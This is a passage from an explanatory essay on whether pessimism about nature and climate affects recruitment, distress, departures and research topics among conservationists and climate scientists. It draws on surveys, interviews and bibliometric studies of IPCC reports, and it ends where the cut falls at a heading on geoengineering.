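Degrees are also a poor measure of who enters the profession. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Field of degree*, which covers US workers with a natural resources degree, only 3% worked as conservation scientists in 2023, and 14% worked in the life, physical and social sciences altogether. A shortage of jobs, rather than the field's bleak outlook, may explain why a graduate who wanted to work in conservation ended up in sales. Applications to conservation courses would be a better measure, since they include people who did not get a place, but there seems to be no comparable national series.

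### What students say about their choices

Asking students directly should get closer to the cause. Education Week (2022) reported a survey of more than 1,000 teenagers in which just over a quarter said the threat of climate change had affected their career plans, and one in five said it had influenced what they wanted to study. The Wall Street Journal's *Young People Are Worried About Climate Change* reports that nearly 70% of almost 16,000 young Americans surveyed said environmental concerns may affect their choice of career. Much of the gap is probably due to the difference between "has affected" and "may affect". Neither figure distinguishes students who were drawn to environmental work from those who were put off it.

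The most informative study on this is Stafford (2025), *How Is Climate Change Impacting the Educational Choices and Career Plans of Undergraduates?* Stafford, an economist at William & Mary, a public university in Virginia, emailed a survey to all 7,026 undergraduates there, and 2,392 (34%) answered. The invitation did not mention climate change, so worried students had no special reason to reply. About 85% of respondents agreed that climate change was one of the world's most important social problems, but only 15% said that concern about it had affected their choice of major, and 17% said it had affected their career plans.

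Most of those who described what they had done had moved towards the problem. Eighty-three had added a second major, over half of them in environmental science and policy, and 31 had changed major, most often to subjects such as biology, geology and conservation. Students said they wanted to learn about the problem, work on it or avoid making it worse. One gave up an interest in computer science partly because of the energy data centres use.

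Stafford quotes no student who avoided environmental work because it seemed hopeless. The closest is one who wanted to enjoy the Earth while it was still possible. Another dropped the idea of graduate school as a waste of time and wanted to start helping the planet at once. This is a different worry from Swaisgood and Sheppard's, because urgency may bring people to a cause and still leave the field with fewer researchers.

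Stafford's respondents were also more confident about their own contribution than about the overall result. About two in five agreed that human ingenuity would solve climate change, but 78% of women and 67% of other students thought they could contribute to a sustainable future. Many evidently did not think doubtful odds made their own efforts pointless.

Students who had taken a class focused on climate change were about three times as likely as others to say that climate change had affected their plans. The class may have changed their minds, or they may have chosen it because they already cared. A national survey gives some reason to doubt that classes have much effect. Shealy, Katz and Godwin (2021), in *Predicting engineering students' desire to address climate change in their careers*, surveyed 4,605 American engineering students in their last semester and found that the topics they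 had studied did not strongly predict this desire. A sense of personal responsibility and a view of climate change as a technical problem rather than a social one were among the strongest predictors. Engineers who see it that way can presumably imagine what they would do about it. But the survey measured intentions, and NAAEE's summary of the study, *Factors that contribute to engineering students choosing a career in climate change*, notes that some of the students may never have acted on them.

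In Britain, *Climate anxiety, coping strategies and planning for the future* (Daeninck, Kioupi and Vercammen, 2023) compared 249 students on environmental degrees with 224 on other degrees. The environmental students were more anxious about climate change, averaging 26.8 against 21.3 on a scale from 13 to 65. They were also more likely to consider climate change when planning their careers, as would be expected of people who had already chosen an environmental degree. Like the survey of conservationists, the study does not show whether anxious students choose environmental degrees or the degrees make students anxious.

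Daeninck and colleagues' result is compatible with the finding that conservationists are optimists, because a person can expect her life to go well and still worry about the climate. The result shows that worry did not keep these students away, but any students it did keep away would be in the other group or not at university.

None of these studies separates the effect of pessimism from those of jobs, pay and news coverage. As warming forecasts became more familiar, employers also created jobs in renewable energy and journalists wrote more about the climate. A student who chose environmental science in 2020 could have been responding to any of these, and may not know which mattered most. The researchers also asked about concern rather than the expectation of failure, and a student may be very concerned but still assume that governments will act in time.

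### Bad news as a reason to join

The rival explanation is that a dire problem attracts people because it is dire. On the expectancy-value model, bad news can make a goal seem more important even as it makes success seem less likely, so the students who care most may become keener to join. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Climate careers* (2021), a blog post that quotes a press report, describes a 23-year-old sustainability consultant who felt that no other career was worth pursuing once she had learned how damaged ecosystems were. According to the same report, college administrators saw "surging numbers" of students in environmental degrees. American degree counts also show growth, but bachelor's degrees in agriculture and natural resources rose by only 0.2% in the last year before that report.

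Some conservationists gave Papworth and colleagues reasons of this kind. Forty-eight mentioned concern and 22 said that the world needed people to do the work. One person could give both reasons, so between 18% and 27% of respondents gave at least one. More people mentioned love. If most conservationists join because of an attachment to nature that began in childhood, a bleak outlook may neither discourage nor attract many newcomers.

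In their 2011 reply, Swaisgood and Sheppard came close to this view. They warned that children were spending less time in nature, and doubted that television could produce the next generation of conservationists. Recruitment could therefore fall for that reason even if lecturers were optimistic.

A bleak outlook can also deter some students while attracting others. Suppose 1,000 students take an introductory course, and 100 would continue in conservation if they heard a hopeful account of the field. A bleak account puts off 30 of those 100 but persuades 50 others that the problem needs them. The field then gains 120 recruits instead of 100, but Swaisgood's idealistic student is among the 30 it lost. Whether the field becomes more pessimistic depends on the temperaments of the 50 who replaced them.

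### Evidence that would separate the two

Lecturers could run an experiment in which they gave a randomly chosen half of an introductory class an accurate account of conservation that emphasised losses, and the other half an equally accurate account that emphasised achievements. Beforehand, all the students would take the LOT-R, a test of optimism, and answer questions about how much they valued nature. Researchers would then record who took the next course and who applied for jobs in the field. Random assignment would ensure that jobs, pay and news coverage were the same for both groups on average.

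If the bleak account deters people, fewer of those who heard it should continue, and the loss should be greatest among optimists. If bad news attracts people who value the goal highly, more should continue, and the gain should come from students who cared most about nature at the start. If 20% continued after the hopeful account and 15% after the bleak one, researchers would need about 900 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One lecture may also be a poor substitute for years in a gloomy department, so finding no effect would not show that a bleak outlook has none.

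Following students for longer would fill that gap. Universities could give the LOT-R to new students of conservation and of neighbouring subjects such as zoology in their first week, before teaching can change their outlook, and repeat it every few years with everyone, including those who leave. If Swaisgood and Sheppard are right, the conservation students should start out less optimistic than the zoologists, and the difference should grow with each intake. If the two groups start out equal and the conservationists score higher five years later, the optimism that Papworth and colleagues found comes either from less optimistic people leaving or from the work itself. Follow-up interviews with those who left would help to show which.

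## Who stays, who is worn down and who leaves

People already in a field who expect it to fail may become distressed, get less done, or leave, but these effects need not go together. For example, a distressed conservationist may work longer hours than her colleagues, and a cheerful one may leave for a permanent job at a bank. Researchers have studied distress in both climate science and conservation biology, but they know much less about output and very little about who leaves and why.

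### Distress among conservationists

The main evidence on conservationists comes from *Supporting conservationists' mental health through better working conditions* (Pienkowski, Keane and colleagues, 2023). It covers 2,311 professionals in 122 countries who answered the same online survey the team used in its earlier work on optimism. Respondents filled in the Kessler scale, ten questions about how often they had had symptoms such as feeling nervous or worthless. Scores run from 10 to 50, and the average was 20.9. Of the respondents, 14.8% scored between 25 and 29, which suggests moderate distress, and another 13.0% scored in the severe range above that.

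The total, 27.8%, is little help in judging whether conservation is an unusually distressing career. Pienkowski told Mongabay in 2026 that there are no data to compare conservationists with the general public. The team also warns against applying the figure to all conservationists, because people with strong feelings may have been more likely to respond. The figure also depends on the cut-off for distress. An early analysis that the team's Life in Conservation project put online found "high or very high" distress in 41.3% of respondents. It covered 2,281 people, almost as many as the published analysis, so most of the difference probably comes from the cut-off.

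Comparisons between respondents are more useful because they show which factors were associated with distress. Several of those below concern the balance between effort and reward. In the sociologist Johannes Siegrist's model, people suffer when they put more into a job than they get back in pay, respect and security. Pienkowski and colleagues added questions specific to conservation, including whether respondents were satisfied with their own contribution. The last column converts each difference into points on the Kessler scale, where one standard deviation was 7 points.

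| Comparison between respondents | Difference in distress (standard deviations) | Rough difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation more optimistic about life in general | 0.29 lower | 2.0 |
| One standard deviation greater imbalance of effort over reward | 0.27 higher | 1.9 |
| Satisfied with support from friends and family, rather than dissatisfied | 0.25 lower | 1.8 |
| Satisfied with own contribution to conservation, rather than dissatisfied | 0.24 lower | 1.7 |
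| Under constant time pressure from a heavy workload, rather than not | 0.11 higher | 0.8 |
| One standard deviation more optimistic about conservation | 0.05 lower | 0.4 |

Secure jobs also went with lower distress, and working for an organisation that might not exist in five years went with higher distress.

Optimism about conservation comes last in the table. Pienkowski and colleagues infer that respondents may be less distressed by the overall loss of nature than by doubts about whether they are helping to prevent it. If so, many conservationists judge their work by its marginal effect and can bear poor overall odds as long as they think they are making a difference.

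This calls for caution because the comparisons in the table are not equally wide. The workload figure compares people who agreed with a statement to people who disagreed, while the figure for optimism about conservation compares people only one standard deviation apart. It would be fairer to compare people one standard deviation above the average with people one standard deviation below it, which makes the difference for optimism 0.10, almost the same as for workload. Satisfaction with one's contribution still matters more than twice as much as either, but pessimism looks about as harmful as a heavy workload.

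The published figure of 0.05 may also leave out part of the harm that pessimism does. A conservationist who expects a species to die out whatever she does has good reason to be dissatisfied with her contribution, and this dissatisfaction may be what distresses her. The model behind the figure compares people with the same balance of effort and reward, a balance that includes satisfaction with one's contribution, so it removes some of the distress that pessimism would cause in this way.

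Distress can also cause the dissatisfaction. People who feel worthless tend to think little of their work, and one of the ten Kessler questions is about how often the respondent has felt hopeless. Pienkowski's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Understanding neglected connections between nature, conservation, and mental health*, cites a study of 211 Japanese workers in which an imbalance of effort and reward led to distress, and distress made the imbalance worse. The conservationists answered only once, so nobody can tell whether their distress or their dissatisfaction came first.

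The team also tested whether distress depended on how satisfied people were with progress towards shared goals, such as stopping the loss of species. This is a judgement about the present, not a forecast, but it too made little difference. In the preliminary online analysis, people one standard deviation more satisfied were 0.054 standard deviations less distressed. Pienkowski repeated the test in his thesis with a revised model and again found a small association.

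Newcomers were more distressed than veterans, with respondents who had 5 years in conservation scoring 0.19 standard deviations higher than those with 15. If pessimism about nature were the main cause, one would expect the reverse, since veterans were more pessimistic. Veterans may have better jobs. People also tend to become less distressed as they age, and when Pienkowski included both age and experience in the model, each accounted for about half of the original difference. Progress towards personal goals may also help explain the difference, since his thesis found that respondents who had worked in conservation for longer were more satisfied with that progress, though less satisfied with progress towards shared goals.

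### What climate scientists report

There seems to be no comparable study of climate scientists. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (2024), by psychologists at the University of Bath, is the best summary of the existing work. It found about twenty relevant publications, of which only seven contained original data, and every country involved was rich and Western. None reported on diagnosed mental illness. They described painful emotions, which the reviewers regard as a reasonable reaction to the facts.

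Three of the publications analysed letters from the same project, "Is This How You Feel", which invited climate scientists to write about their emotions. The psychologist Susan Clayton (2018) studied 43 of the letters and counted 13 mentions of frustration, 11 of concern, 9 of sadness and 11 of hopefulness. Scientists who volunteer to write about their feelings are unlikely to be typical, and counting words does not measure how strongly they felt.

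One advantage of the letters over the surveys is that some scientists wrote twice. Duggan and colleagues (2021) compared the two rounds and found that fear and anger came up more often in the second. Hope did too, rising from 48 mentions to 71, but fewer of the later letters based it on particular improvements the writer had noticed. More of the hope was a wish that things would change, alongside gloomy remarks about the present. In C. R. Snyder's terms, these scientists still wanted to reach the goal but saw fewer ways to get there. Counting only how often the word "hope" appeared would have made it seem that they were becoming more hopeful.

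In a more recent survey for *Switzerland’s climate researchers reveal the emotional side of science*, journalists at Swissinfo, the international service of the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation, questioned 80 climate researchers in Switzerland around the tenth anniversary of the Paris Agreement. Of these, 72% said that their work or the changing climate affected them emotionally, and 31% said that this happened several times a week. Asked about their outlook, 36% chose "alarmed but determined", 35% chose "cautiously optimistic", and 27% chose either "deeply pessimistic" or "disengaged or emotionally fatigued".

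That last group combines pessimistic and fatigued scientists, so it does not show whether pessimism wears researchers down. A deeply pessimistic scientist may be working as hard as ever, and a fatigued one may be confident that governments will eventually act. The 27% is about 22 people. Even if the 80 respondents had been a random sample, the true share among Swiss climate researchers could be anywhere from about 18% to 38%. Swissinfo does not give a response rate.

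In the individual interviews, scientists responded differently to the same facts. Reto Knutti, a climate physicist who has taught and researched for nearly 30 years, said he had developed ways of dealing with his emotions and did not feel anxious, though some of his students did. Sonia Seneviratne, who studies extreme weather, said she had been more pessimistic 20 years earlier, when there were no solutions. Mylène Jacquemart, who studies natural hazards in the mountains, is sad that children may not know the Alps as she does, and says this motivates her because better hazard forecasts help people prepare. All three still work in the field, and a journalist looking for climate researchers would be unlikely to interview one who had left.

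### Keeping the problem at a distance

Some climate scientists protect themselves by thinking about the consequences of their work as little as they can. Lesley Head and Theresa Harada (2017) interviewed climate scientists who kept work and home apart for this reason. One said they would be in poor shape if they thought about climate change all the time. Another compared the habit to not thinking about one's own death every day. In one of 16 interviews that Renouf (2021) carried out around the time of the 2019 Australian bushfires, a scientist was amazed at how much a person could know and still put aside.

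Suppressing emotions may allow a scientist to continue for decades, though it is easy to mistake for indifference. However, *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* raises the possibility that constant suppression uses up the capacity to control emotions and leads to burnout. This idea comes from general psychological theory, since nobody has followed climate scientists for long enough to see what happens to those who suppress their feelings.

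Some of Renouf's interviewees had gone further and accepted that humanity had lost the fight to stop climate change, and they seemed calmer for it. Renouf asked whether this was acceptance or resignation. The difference matters because a scientist who has accepted missed targets may still do useful work, while one who has resigned herself may turn up every day without trying to change anything. Both would score low on a distress questionnaire, so measuring distress alone would miss the harm of resignation.

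Scientists' silence about their feelings may also make matters worse. Seven environmental scientists from across the United States attended two days of group therapy, which the researchers who studied the sessions described in The Conversation. One participant said that colleagues never discussed how climate change made them feel, and had wondered whether others felt the same. Scientists can apparently be unaware of how their colleagues feel about climate change, even though IPCC authors can guess their colleagues' average forecast of warming quite accurately.

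Participants found the therapy sessions valuable at the time, but there was no comparison group, and nobody knows how long the benefit lasted. A Swedish film crew had brought the seven together for a documentary, and as strangers they may have talked more freely than members of one department would. The researchers want more research before universities offer such therapy routinely. The sessions may have relieved some distress, but they provide no evidence on whether therapy would keep anyone in the field.

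### How conservationists keep going

*What makes conservationists persevere* (Loffeld, Black and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 22 conservationists about what helps them continue. The interviews took place between March and June 2017 and lasted 74 minutes on average. All 22 had recently worked in conservation and had experience in poorer countries rich in wildlife. Loffeld recruited them at the University of Kent, at a conference in India and through the team's contacts. She then sorted their answers into themes and counted how many people had raised each one.

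Eighteen of the 22 described conservation as a calling. One had known at the age of six what she or he would do. The interviewees mentioned six ways of keeping up their motivation:

- appreciating what goes well and staying optimistic, partly by accepting what one person can manage;
- reconnecting with the reasons for doing the work, for instance by going back to the field;
- reflecting on their lives and setting goals;
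- finding chances to learn;
- spending time with colleagues who give them energy;
- setting limits on working hours.

Most of this advice would suit a nurse or a teacher, and Loffeld and colleagues note that doctors use similar strategies. But some interviewees described ways of coping with expected failure in particular. One advised working at whatever scale is manageable and joining up with others who do the same. A senior manager noticed that their team worked hard without any sense of achievement, so the team now makes sure that each member does one thing every year to be proud of. This gives people a goal they can reach, though it doesn't improve the odds for nature as a whole.

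One interviewee described how passion for the work leads a person to work longer and perform better, so colleagues expect more and more, until the person burns out and performs worse. This interviewee had thought about finding another job, but began leaving the office between five and six o'clock, with the support of an understanding boss, and gradually looked forward to work again. Because distress and output can rise together for a while, a manager who judged staff wellbeing by output would see the problem only after it had become serious.

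People who value a goal enough to pursue it at poor odds will also put up with conditions that others would refuse. Mohan, a doctor and conservation leader, told Mongabay that conservationists work "to the need" and not to their capacity, and the need in conservation has no limit. A worsening outlook would increase it, so expecting failure could exhaust people through overwork long before it made them give up.

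Loffeld and colleagues interviewed only people who had persevered, so they did not establish that their six strategies work. People who left may have set goals and enjoyed their colleagues' company just as much, and researchers would have to ask them the same questions to find out. The sample was also small and English-speaking, and one interviewee later became an author of the paper, which the team discloses.

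It is also unclear whether improving conservationists' morale would help them achieve more. In his thesis, Pienkowski found no evidence that more optimistic conservationists do more for nature, and he pointed out that nobody had shown that lost motivation is what holds conservation back.

### Accounts of leaving

Nobody seems to have measured how many conservationists leave the field, let alone how many leave because they expect to fail. Pienkowski wrote in 2022 that data on staff turnover and people entering and leaving conservation were scarce. The United Kingdom has about 18,000 conservation professionals, according to official statistics, but many countries have no such estimate. There is also no agreed definition of a conservationist, so it is unclear whether a ranger who becomes a geography teacher and takes her class to the reserve has left conservation.

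Some accounts of leaving are first-hand, and others describe someone else's experience. Two of the people Loffeld and colleagues interviewed spoke about their own working conditions. One had resigned from a job because of overcontrolling leaders, and the other, who burned out, had considered resigning because of overwork.

Accounts of other people's departures give more weight to despair. One interviewee said that people leave conservation because they feel they are pushing against a "behemoth" and cannot change anything. The same person described returning to a place after a couple of years and finding it completely gone. Mohan spoke of people "just very quietly giving up". Jessie Panazzolo, who founded the support group Lonely Conservationists, told Mongabay about a student who changed subject after hearing a prominent conservationist say that there was no use in starting a conservation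 career. Swaisgood and Sheppard feared this kind of loss, but this is a single case that reached Mongabay second-hand.

Those who had lost all hope and left were not there to be interviewed, so this evidence does not establish that people leave because of their bosses and that observers only imagine the despair. Someone who resigned from one job but is still in conservation has a different story from someone who left the field altogether. But observers can also be wrong about why a colleague left, especially if they are worn down themselves and assume the colleague felt the same. A person who leaves a cause for a higher salary may also find it easier to say that the cause is hopeless.

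Loffeld and colleagues' other interviews also point towards working conditions. Four themes dominated what people said about frustration and stress: how their organisations were run, working conditions, work-life balance and supervisors. People repeatedly mentioned unfair decisions about pay and promotion. The state of nature was not a theme of its own, but it came up under the emotional demands of the work. However, Loffeld asked about work, so people may have talked more about their employers than if she had asked what they feared for the future.

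### Pay and jobs

Insecure work is a simpler explanation for many departures. A careers organisation surveyed nearly 200 conservationists and found that job-seekers applied for an average of 39 posts a year. Employers told it that some vacancies attract hundreds of applications. Pienkowski cites these figures but cautions that he could not find details of how the organisation did the survey. He argues that there may be many more aspiring conservationists than paid jobs, so that employers can offer poor terms. People who can afford to work for little or nothing stay, and others have to leave.

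Some conservationists would leave for financial reasons whatever they thought about the future of nature. According to Rachel Graham, who runs a marine charity in Belize, people with doctorates wonder whether they can ever support a family and remain in conservation. People with family money can stay even if they are pessimistic, so the proportion of such people would be higher in surveys of working conservationists than among those who entered the field.

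The surplus of applicants also hides departures. Panazzolo says that if one person leaves because of bad treatment, there are usually many others willing to take the job. A charity could lose a fifth of its staff every year, still fill every post and look stable from outside. But it would lose experience, which matters because a biologist may need years to get to know a forest and the people who live around it.

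Pessimism and insecure work are hard to separate because they often have the same cause. Pienkowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the world spends about a tenth of what it would need to spend on conservation to meet its biodiversity targets. This shortage makes governments likely to miss the targets and also leads to short contracts and low pay. One would therefore expect the places with the worst funding to have both the gloomiest conservationists and the most departures, even if gloom never caused anyone to leave.

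Some people leave climate work because they are dismissed rather than because they have lost hope. In February 2025 the United States government dismissed hundreds of employees of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs some of the country's main climate laboratories. Two months later it dismissed the experts, most of them volunteers, who were preparing the next National Climate Assessment, a report on how warming affects the country. Colleagues who kept their jobs had new reasons to fear for their own posts and to doubt that the government would act on climate change.

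Suppose researchers had surveyed American climate scientists in 2024 and again after the cuts. They would probably find that pessimism had risen and more people had left, but this wouldn't show that pessimism caused the departures. To test that, they could compare scientists whose funding and jobs were secure. If the pessimists in this group still left more often than the optimists, there would be stronger evidence that pessimism was a cause.

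### What the missing people could change

Survivorship bias affects nearly all of this evidence. One scientist in Head and Harada's interviews said of hostile attacks from politicians and the media that if such things get you down "then you are no longer a climate scientist". The Bath reviewers take this to mean that scientists must be stoical or risk their standing. It could also simply mean that scientists who are worn down leave the field, and so are not there to be interviewed.

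The bias could be large enough to hide a strong effect. Suppose 1,000 people join a field, half of them expect it to fail, and expecting failure doubles the risk of distress from 20% to 40%. If enough of the distressed people who expect failure then leave, while everyone else stays, the two groups still in the field could have the same rate of distress.

| | Expect failure | Do not expect failure |
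|---|---|---|
| Joined the field | 500 | 500 |
| Became distressed | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| Left | 125 | 0 |
| Still in the field | 375 | 500 |
| Distressed among those still in the field | 75 (20%) | 100 (20%) |

In this example, expecting failure doubled the risk of distress and drove out a quarter of those who held that belief. But a survey of the 875 people still in the field would find the same rate of distress among those who expect failure and those who don't, wrongly suggesting that the belief does no harm. Respondents to the survey by Pienkowski and colleagues had worked in conservation for 12 years on average. Over that time, losing a quarter of a group amounts to about 2.4% a year, which employers could easily overlook.

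This example is deliberately extreme because it assumes that no distressed people in the more hopeful group leave. If half of the distressed people in each group left, the survey would find distress in 25% of those who expect failure and 11% of the others. The gap would be smaller than the true one but still obvious. Departures can hide the effect completely only if distressed pessimists leave more often than equally distressed colleagues who have hope.

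That is plausible, because someone with a miserable job might put up with it as long as she thinks it achieves something. But if disappointed optimists are the quickest to leave, the bias would run the other way, and a survey would make pessimism look more harmful than it is.

Departures could also explain why veterans are less distressed than newcomers. If distress follows a normal distribution and the most distressed tenth of a group leaves, the average for the rest falls by about 0.19 standard deviations, the same as the gap between conservationists with 5 years' experience and those with 15. Losing a tenth over ten years means losing about 1% a year. Some contented people also leave and some very distressed people stay, so more than a tenth would have to leave to produce this gap, but ordinary turnover could still account for all of it without anyone becoming less distressed.

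Pienkowski proposed an experiment that could avoid some of these problems. Researchers would randomly assign the staff of British conservation charities to read an optimistic, pessimistic or unrelated text every week, and then compare how many days each group took off sick. Charities may already keep records of sick days.

But sick leave measures only how the people who stayed are coping. The charities would also need to record who resigned over the next few years and ask them why, perhaps a few months into their new jobs, when they no longer needed a reference.

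## How much is published, and on which subjects

Researchers who leave a field are hard to trace, but the papers of those who stay are public. If expecting failure wears people down, they may publish less or change subject, for instance from how to prevent a problem to how to live with it.

### Growth in both literatures

*A Topography of Climate Change Research* (Callaghan, Minx and Forster, 2020) counts papers on climate change in the Web of Science, a large index of scientific journals, and groups them into the periods between the IPCC's main reports. The last column gives the average number of papers per year in each period.

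| Period | Papers on climate change | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1989 | 1,167 | 292 |
| 1990–1994 | 8,539 | 1,708 |
| 1995–2000 | 21,716 | 3,619 |
| 2001–2006 | 38,750 | 6,458 |
| 2007–2013 | 134,413 | 19,202 |
| 2014–2018 | 201,606 | 40,321 |

Researchers published almost as many papers in the last five years of the count as in the previous 28.

Growth may have slowed since. In May 2026 the IPCC estimated that about 50,000 climate papers are published a year. Callaghan and colleagues' projection for 2019 to 2021, which assumed no further growth, works out to about 46,500 a year. But the IPCC gave only a round figure and did not explain how it counted the papers, so the two numbers may not be comparable.

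In *The past and future role of conservation science in saving biodiversity*, Williams, Balmford and Wilcove (2020) estimate from publication rates that conservation science is about ten times larger than it was in the mid-1980s.

The literatures of climate science and conservation biology both grew quickly over decades in which governments kept missing their targets. A field's total output can grow even if pessimism makes individual researchers publish less, so this growth doesn't show that pessimism leaves researchers' output unharmed. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers who each publish two papers a year, or 20,000 in total. Later it has 30,000 researchers, and 60% of them expect failure and publish only one paper a year each as a result. If the others still publish two, the field produces 42,000 papers a year, more than double its earlier output.

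The number of papers can also grow for reasons unrelated to researchers' morale. Callaghan and colleagues found 182 climate change papers from 2014 to 2018 that mentioned the Zika virus, which no earlier climate change paper had mentioned in its title or abstract. An outbreak in Brazil had made the virus a public health emergency, and many of the researchers who responded presumably did not think of themselves as climate scientists. The overall count includes only papers that mention climate change directly, so it also rises when ecologists or engineers start using the phrase for work they were already doing.

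A shrinking literature would be no easier to interpret, because events such as the American dismissals of 2025 could lower output and morale together.

### What a better test would need

The surveys of climate scientists and conservationists recorded people's outlook, and Callaghan and colleagues recorded research output, but none of them recorded both. A research team could combine the two for IPCC authors, whose names and papers are public. With the authors' permission, the team could match each person's answers in a survey of expected warming to the papers that person published in the five years before and after it.

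Comparing each scientist with her own earlier record would remove many differences between people, such as the tendency of laboratory heads to have their names on more papers. A scientist may also become gloomy after journals reject her work, so the team would need to check whether her output started to fall before or after her gloomy answer.

One survey might be too small to show whether pessimists publish less. Wynes and colleagues had 211 respondents. If half were pessimists, a study of that size would probably detect only a difference in output of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It could easily miss a fall of 5% or 10%, which over a whole field would amount to thousands of papers a year. A count of papers also would not reveal the resignation loop that Malavasi describes.

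### Which temperatures researchers study

Bibliometric studies provide more evidence about which subjects researchers choose. Most IPCC authors expect more than 2 °C of warming, so one might expect their papers to deal mainly with warming above that level.

In *Betting on the best case* (2021), Jehn, Schneider and colleagues tested this on the IPCC's fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, and its special reports up to 2020. They counted how often each temperature in degrees Celsius appeared in the text and compared these counts with Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman's estimate of how likely each amount of warming is at a given concentration of carbon dioxide.

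More than half of the mentions of warming levels were of 1.5 °C. Warming of 3 °C or more accounted for just over 10%, although it has a probability of about two-thirds at 700 parts per million, a concentration that many scenarios pass by 2100. Warming of 6 °C or more has a probability of 10% at that concentration and accounted for less than 1% of the mentions.

The size of the mismatch depends on the assumed greenhouse gas concentration and on whether the count includes the IPCC's special report on 1.5 °C, which mentions that figure often. Jehn and colleagues found a smaller gap at 550 parts per million, roughly where the policies that governments had announced by 2020 would lead. They report that without the special report, the mentions and the probabilities overlapped at about that concentration. They still found too little on high temperatures at 550 parts per million, but their most striking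 numbers come from the more pessimistic assumption about emissions.

The method is also crude, because it counts temperatures that don't refer to global warming. The IPCC's 2014 report on impacts mentions 8 °C three times, but one mention is about local warming in the Arctic and another is about the water temperature that suits salmon. Such errors were most common at high temperatures, so the count overstated the already thin coverage of extreme warming.

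A second study, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022), extended the count to all the IPCC's reports up to April 2022. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2 °C about equally often. The balance shifted towards 2 °C in the fifth assessment and towards 1.5 °C in the sixth, where only 14% of mentions were of temperatures above 2 °C. This time, leaving out the special report lowered the share for 1.5 °C only from 49% to 45%.

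Better news about the climate does not seem to explain the shift. When Jehn, Kemp and colleagues wrote, projections of warming under existing policies were between 2.5 and 2.9 °C. Scientists had ruled out both very high and very low estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. A turn to nearer dates does not explain the shift either, because the years mentioned in the reports had changed little since the fourth assessment.

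### Targets and worst cases

When Jehn posted the 2022 paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that the count had missed much of the research. Studies of the damage from warming often use RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that leads to about 4.3 °C of warming. A paper on wheat yields "under RCP8.5" is about an extremely hot world even if it never mentions 4.3 °C. The reader thought that IPCC authors mentioned 1.5 and 2 °C so often simply because those were the Paris limits.

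Jehn replied that his team had also counted mentions of scenarios, and that those of RCP8.5 had risen by about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, a much smaller change than the shift in mentions of temperatures. This supports his claim that the emphasis on temperatures changed, but it also supports the reader's claim that researchers never stopped studying extreme warming. Another commenter proposed checking how many mentions of low temperatures appear next to phrases such as "Paris Agreement" or "well below", which would help to separate policy statements from research on a 1.5 °C world.

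Selective citation is a further reason not to treat IPCC reports as a sample of all research. Callaghan and colleagues found that the share of the literature that IPCC authors cite had fallen from 60% to 20%. Among the papers the IPCC cited, work on adaptation was overrepresented by a factor of 2.2 and work on buildings was underrepresented by a factor of 3.3.

If both Jehn and his critic are right, researchers have concentrated on 1.5 and 2 °C, because governments chose those limits, and on about 4 °C, because a standard scenario leads there. Jehn said in the same discussion that the gap was mainly between 2 and 3.5 °C. The median forecast of IPCC authors, 2.7 °C, is in the middle of that gap, so the warming they consider most likely may be among the least studied.

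Policy is a better explanation for this than optimism, since most people who write about 1.5 °C do not expect the world to stay below it. The timing also fits. Governments formally adopted the 2 °C goal in 2010, and the next IPCC assessment emphasised 2 °C. In 2015 they added the aim of 1.5 °C and asked the IPCC for a report on it, and the following assessment emphasised 1.5 °C. The critics' main alternative, that IPCC authors merely repeat the targets more often, also makes policy the cause, but the critics disagree with Jehn about whether the research itself changed.

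Jehn and colleagues add that climate scientists may prefer cautious statements because opponents have long accused them of alarmism. The evidence for such caution is mixed. Galiani and colleagues (2026), quoted in a Spectator Australia opinion column, found that the IPCC's public summaries lean towards the more severe end of its technical evidence, though almost never by choosing worst-case emissions. IPCC authors could be cautious about which levels of warming they discuss and still emphasise the more severe effects.

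### Adaptation as surrender

Researchers can also avoid a subject because studying it looks like giving up. The two main branches of climate policy are mitigation, which means cutting emissions, and adaptation, which means changing how people live so that warming does them less harm, for example by building sea walls.

*Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007), a commentary in Nature, argued that policymakers saw adaptation as an important option in the 1980s but that it then became almost unmentionable among people who wanted to cut emissions. In 1992 Al Gore called adaptation "a kind of laziness", an arrogant faith that people could react in time to save themselves. Richard Klein, a climate specialist at the Stockholm Environment Institute, told Pacific Standard that nobody used to talk about adaptation because people thought it "meant giving up on mitigation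 efforts" (*Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation*).

The reluctance did harm in the Philippines. Manila Bay and other areas flood more because the sea is rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year and because people pump so much groundwater that the land sinks by several centimetres a year. If the sea rises 3 millimetres while the land sinks 3 centimetres, climate change causes only about 9% of the change in water level. Pielke and colleagues complained that policymakers had begun to acknowledge the threat from sea-level rise while ignoring the pumping.

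They blamed funding rules as well as people's attitudes. The United Nations climate convention defined adaptation narrowly, as a response to human-caused warming. Rich countries' contributions were voluntary and meant to cover only the extra cost that warming added to problems such as floods and disease. A village that needed protection from ordinary storms did not qualify, even if it would need the same protection in a warmer world.

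The taboo probably affected research as well as policy, but there is less evidence of its effect on research. Pielke and colleagues, who were arguing for more spending on adaptation, quoted politicians and analysed treaties but did not count papers or interview scientists who had avoided the subject. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) found that the literature on how much adaptation could achieve was "less well developed than for mitigation". However, this may be because adaptation is harder to study, since what works depends so much on the place.

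The taboo on adaptation then weakened. Gore told The Economist that he no longer thought adaptation took effort away from prevention, a remark Pielke quotes in *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*. By 2018 adaptation was among the fastest-growing subjects that Callaghan and colleagues identified.

Researchers and politicians avoided the subject of adaptation while they still hoped that cutting emissions would be enough, partly because they did not want to weaken that hope. The subject became respectable as they accepted that some warming was unavoidable. People usually fear that pessimism will discourage useful work, but here it seems to have encouraged it. People in coastal cities would have benefited if this had happened earlier.

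Still, adaptation research may have grown without individual scientists losing hope and changing subject. Governments began to ask for it, developing countries had demanded it since at least 2002, and new people could enter the field while mitigation researchers kept studying mitigation.

### Geoengineering

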